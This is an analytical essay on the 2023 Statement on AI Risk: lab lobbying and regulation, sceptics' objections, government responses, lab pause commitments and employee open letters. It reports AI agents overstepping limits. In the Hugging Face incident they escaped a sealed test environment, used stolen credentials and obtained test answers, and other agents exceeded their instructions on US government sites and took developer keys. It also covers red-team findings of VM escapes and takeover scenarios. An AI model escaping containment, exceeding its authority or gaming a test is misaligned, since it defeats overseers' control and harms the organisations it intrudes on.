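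In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology, though he had recommended nearly the same policy to senators two years earlier. Cheap, capable open models from China had arrived in the meantime, so a company that wanted licences to keep out competitors had even more reason to support them. His reversal makes much more sense if OpenAI had come to want fewer rules.

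According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour safety rules, while the rival group Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million on supporters of lighter regulation. Leading the Future's backers included both Andreessen's firm and Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman was therefore funding a campaign for lighter regulation, even though he belonged to the group Andreessen had cast as "bootleggers" who wanted regulation because they would profit from it.

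LeCun kept making the charge against Anthropic. When the company reported in late 2025 that attackers had used its AI to carry out a cyberattack with very little human involvement, a US senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get rules that would hurt open models, as The Decoder reported in *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

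#### Anthropic's draft bill

By the summer of 2026 all three lab heads were asking for rules again. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release immediately. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the government, beginning with voluntary reviews. Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Axios pointed out that the big labs already have the lawyers and security staff for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Lab heads seeking regulatory capture would make proposals like these, but so would lab heads honestly concerned about the most powerful models, so the proposals are weak evidence of motive.

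Anthropic's draft federal bill is more revealing. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

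This is much weaker than giving an agency the power to stop a release immediately. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider how not blocking the model could harm the public.

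Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to examine the labs' models and would override some state laws on frontier AI. But Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

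Anthropic's draft looks much more like an attempt to replace stronger state rules with weak federal ones than an attempt to burden smaller rivals. To burden them, Anthropic should have demanded rigorous and expensive audits, but it did nearly the opposite, and cheap audits would suit a start-up very well. Part of the draft has a less cynical explanation. The Trump administration had restricted access to Anthropic's models that summer, and Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. He also thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

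Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had only translated its published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and that the text did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that people in Washington take a circulated bill as what the sender is asking for. Cimino promised to rewrite the part on state laws. In December, Amodei said that he had not read the document and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He also said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and promised to join the lobbying himself. His explanation may be true, but it is odd because he had publicly called for a powerful regulator a few months earlier.

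Ng and LeCun's accusation has therefore held up less well than the Los Angeles Times's suspicion about the seat at the table. The labs mostly did not push for rules heavy enough to crush their competitors. When bills appeared, OpenAI opposed one and Anthropic drafted another that would have been fairly easy to comply with.

### An unfounded fear

Ng's more basic objection was that he could not see how AI would kill everyone. In his letter of June 2023 he accepted that AI could be biased or inaccurate, take people's jobs and concentrate power. But he expected it to do far more good than harm, and compared the alarm to old panics about elevators causing brain fever and cars being "the devil wagon". The comparison illustrates that people often fear new technology for bad reasons, but it is weaker as an argument about AI, because a list of false alarms leaves out the warnings that came true.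 Ng said he respected Hinton and Bengio and would ask worried people to explain the danger to him.

Bengio had just explained how AI could cause a disaster, and DW summarised his explanation alongside the Statement. A malicious person might tell an AI to do something terrible, or a well-meaning one might specify its goal badly. An AI with a harmless goal might adopt a harmful subgoal to achieve it. Later, competition between AI systems might favour selfish ones, as evolution does among animals. These scenarios don't show that disaster is likely, but they do answer someone who says he can't imagine one.

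LeCun thinks people can build AI systems that are safe and under human control, and says he has made concrete proposals for doing so. Unlike Ng's position, his doesn't depend on AI staying weak.

Many sceptics in 2023 argued instead that the technology was immature. Lazar and colleagues thought runaway AI would need "a significant scientific advance" that nobody could yet anticipate, and Bengio himself described AI that pursued goals in the real world as something for the future. By late 2026, as Newport acknowledges, millions of software developers were using AI agents every day, and OpenAI's experimental agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. Wong had earlier called AI doomerism a decoy, but *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) describes the industry's apocalyptic voices as "harder to dismiss".

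Newport still thinks superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", and that making language models bigger will not be enough. One of his readers replied that the best models scored no more than 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning without language, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Newport also dismisses the labs' expectation that AI will learn to build better AI as a science-fiction trope, while Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks the full version of this process could arrive in 2027. Newport may be right that something is missing, but he doesn't say what it is, and the argument that the technology is immature is much weaker than it was when the Statement came out.

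LeCun's argument has held up better, because greater capability does not necessarily make a system harder to control. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that OpenAI failed to contain its agents on that occasion. Newport attributes it to negligence and says the labs could avoid such accidents by following ordinary safety procedures. People who fear extinction doubt that those procedures would still work on a system much more capable than its supervisors.

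## What governments, companies and staff did next

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. People who share his view think the Statement on AI Risk was right and that the signatories from the labs failed to act on it.

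The Statement called for a "global priority", which governments would have to set. The labs later made more specific promises about their own conduct.

### Governments

Two leaders quoted the Statement word for word, which is the best evidence that it reached governments. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. She also proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, reposted the Statement as soon as it appeared and wrote that "the government is looking very carefully at this." He read it out in October 2023, a week before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Politicians could quote the Statement without committing themselves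 to anything, and so many people could sign it for much the same reason.

The White House was vaguer. When reporters asked about the Statement, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called AI a powerful technology and said "we must first mitigate its risks," which could refer to biased hiring software as easily as to extinction.

Other steps did not clearly result from the Statement. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit about a week after the Statement was published, so it may have helped, but governments rarely plan a summit in a week. The 28 countries that attended and the EU agreed on a declaration that mentioned "catastrophic" harm but not extinction. Britain's AI taskforce is even less likely to have resulted from the Statement, because the government announced it in April 2023, a month earlier.

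Officials were also discussing extinction before 30 May. At Altman's Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence. Eight days later Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. The three executives could already raise their concerns with a prime minister in person, so the Statement probably helped the academics who signed it more than it helped the executives.

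Several signatories went to work for governments. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed as co-author of an annual report on AI, became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023, and Krueger was one of its first research directors. The taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind when he signed, became the institute's research director and later its chief scientist. Jade Leung, OpenAI's governance lead in 2023, became the institute's chief technology officer and then the prime minister's adviser on AI. These appointments are more substantial than a quotation in a speech, but the government might well have hired the same people without the Statement, because few people had worked on the subject and many of them had signed.

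The public was sympathetic but not very frightened. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed American adults about the Statement in June 2023 and found that nearly six in ten supported it. Far more of them named nuclear war than AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Politicians were therefore unlikely to lose many votes by ignoring the Statement.

Official interest faded in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute the same month. Interest revived in 2026 after AI agents broke into real companies' systems, but no firm limits followed. In September, Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States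 would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Governments have agreed nothing on AI development comparable to the binding nuclear weapons treaties they have spent decades negotiating.

### Promises the companies made

Five weeks after the Statement, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Sutskever and Leike led the team. Both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Fortune reported that the team had never received its promised share. This is some of the best evidence for Coxon's side, because the promise was specific and the team's leaders had signed the Statement.

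In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Competition, the usual excuse, is a weak one, because Anthropic knew about its rivals in 2023 and a promise to pause is worth little unless it holds when competitors are close behind.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is better, but it took an accident to improve it. In the Hugging Face attack that July, two of its models broke out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw, and used stolen credentials to get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the attack days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Several outside experts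 thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the critical threshold for hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, which is roughly what its policy required.

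A second halt followed in September, when OpenAI paused training after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Some found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. According to Condon, OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing these incidents on 25 September, and said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

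OpenAI also changed its methods. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make such documents as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power. It then moved frontier training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. These results suggest that the earlier barriers were not good enough, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the results.

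Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus in July that no lab could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI then halted work on its own twice. But it was explaining how it would resume frontier training by 23 October, so the second halt does little to show that a lab could stop for a year and keep its position. OpenAI also made both halts in response to things that had already gone wrong, whereas the Statement was about a danger that nobody could correct afterwards.

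#### The chief executives agree to slow down

The lab heads came closest to a joint commitment on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that the labs needed to pace their development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He thought rogue agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed, and Hassabis had said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

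David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". It was a reasonable challenge, and OpenAI's pause later that month partly met it. Amodei had already written that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Competition law is another obstacle, because rival companies may break it by agreeing to hold back their products.

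It was also unclear whether the chief executives agreed on what "slow" meant, or on what outside oversight would involve, as Berkowitz pointed out.

### Staff who left or spoke out

Some lab signatories made personal sacrifices for their views. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on policy at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising it, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such clauses after the press reported on them, and he kept the shares.

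Leike resigned the following month and wrote that safety at OpenAI had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks. William Saunders, a researcher who had left OpenAI in February, compared the company to the builders of the Titanic and testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. He now works at Anthropic too. Their moves suggest that they objected to how OpenAI was building frontier AI rather than to building it at all.

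In June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and argued that secrecy agreements kept the people who knew most from speaking. They asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
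- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against staff who go public after other channels have failed

Seven of the thirteen signers gave their names, and five of those seven had signed the Statement as lab employees: Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright from OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda from Google DeepMind. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI employees had signed the Statement by name a year earlier, but it was a general warning about AI that their chief executive also signed, while the new complaint was about their employer.

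Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and spoke openly about the risk. He was leading its alignment science team when Coxon resigned, and he supported Coxon in public, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios noted that many people took this for a gaffe or for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. This would be unusual marketing, because investors don't usually like to hear that a company has no plan for controlling its main product.

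Other signatories left OpenAI to start more AI companies. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Murati founded Thinking Machines, where Schulman is now chief scientist. They may run these companies more carefully than OpenAI is run, but they have also added to the number of competitors.

### Later statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely, and "strong public buy-in". CAIS's AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. The call made a much clearer demand than the 2023 Statement, and none of the three lab heads signed it.

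They were more comfortable with a milder text. On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that progress. Unlike the 2023 Statement, the text makes a specific request of a specific government. It does not contain the word "extinction" or call for anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

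Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who signed the 2023 statement, accused the new statement's drafters of "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and the engineers would look bad if they began by praising its benefits for commuters. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thought the drafters had been vague on purpose and that the signatures they gained were worth it. Hendrycks had also accepted vague wording in 2023 in order to gain signatures.

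This time, though, signatories could explain why they signed. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), includes 70 public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, a 2023 signatory, wrote of "a deadly race". Nicholas Joseph, who still leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month and that he didn't know where this would stop. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous but wanted the option to slow down. Schulman signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate, and said the labs should start designing ways to do it before the government got involved.

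Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gives the first day's count, and the total later reached 1,386. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) were anonymous even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text as companies, so some staff still feared speaking up. Signatories were also a small minority of staff. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8 per cent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind.

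Comparing the names with the October 2024 copy of the CAIS list shows how many of the 2023 lab signatories signed again.

| Lab in 2023 | Visible lab signatories in 2023 | Also named on *Pacing the Frontier* | Of those, at Anthropic by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 | 11 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 64 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 108 | 41 | 18 |

The count of 41 is a minimum, because some of the anonymous signatories may also have signed in 2023. People who had left the industry, such as Kokotajlo, Irving and Leung, could not sign a statement for company employees. Even so, 38 per cent is high after three years in which many people changed jobs, and it makes it less likely that most of the lab signatories merely went along with their bosses in 2023.

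At least seven of the twelve chief executives and co-founders on the 2023 list signed again: Amodei, Kaplan, Olah, Schulman, Zaremba, Legg and Sutskever. Jack Clark, who was missing from the visible names in 2023, signed too. Altman and Hassabis were not among the 867 people named on the first day, and neither is among the twenty names at the top of the later list. Their absence probably doesn't mean they disagreed, since Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, and both men backed Amodei's essay in September.
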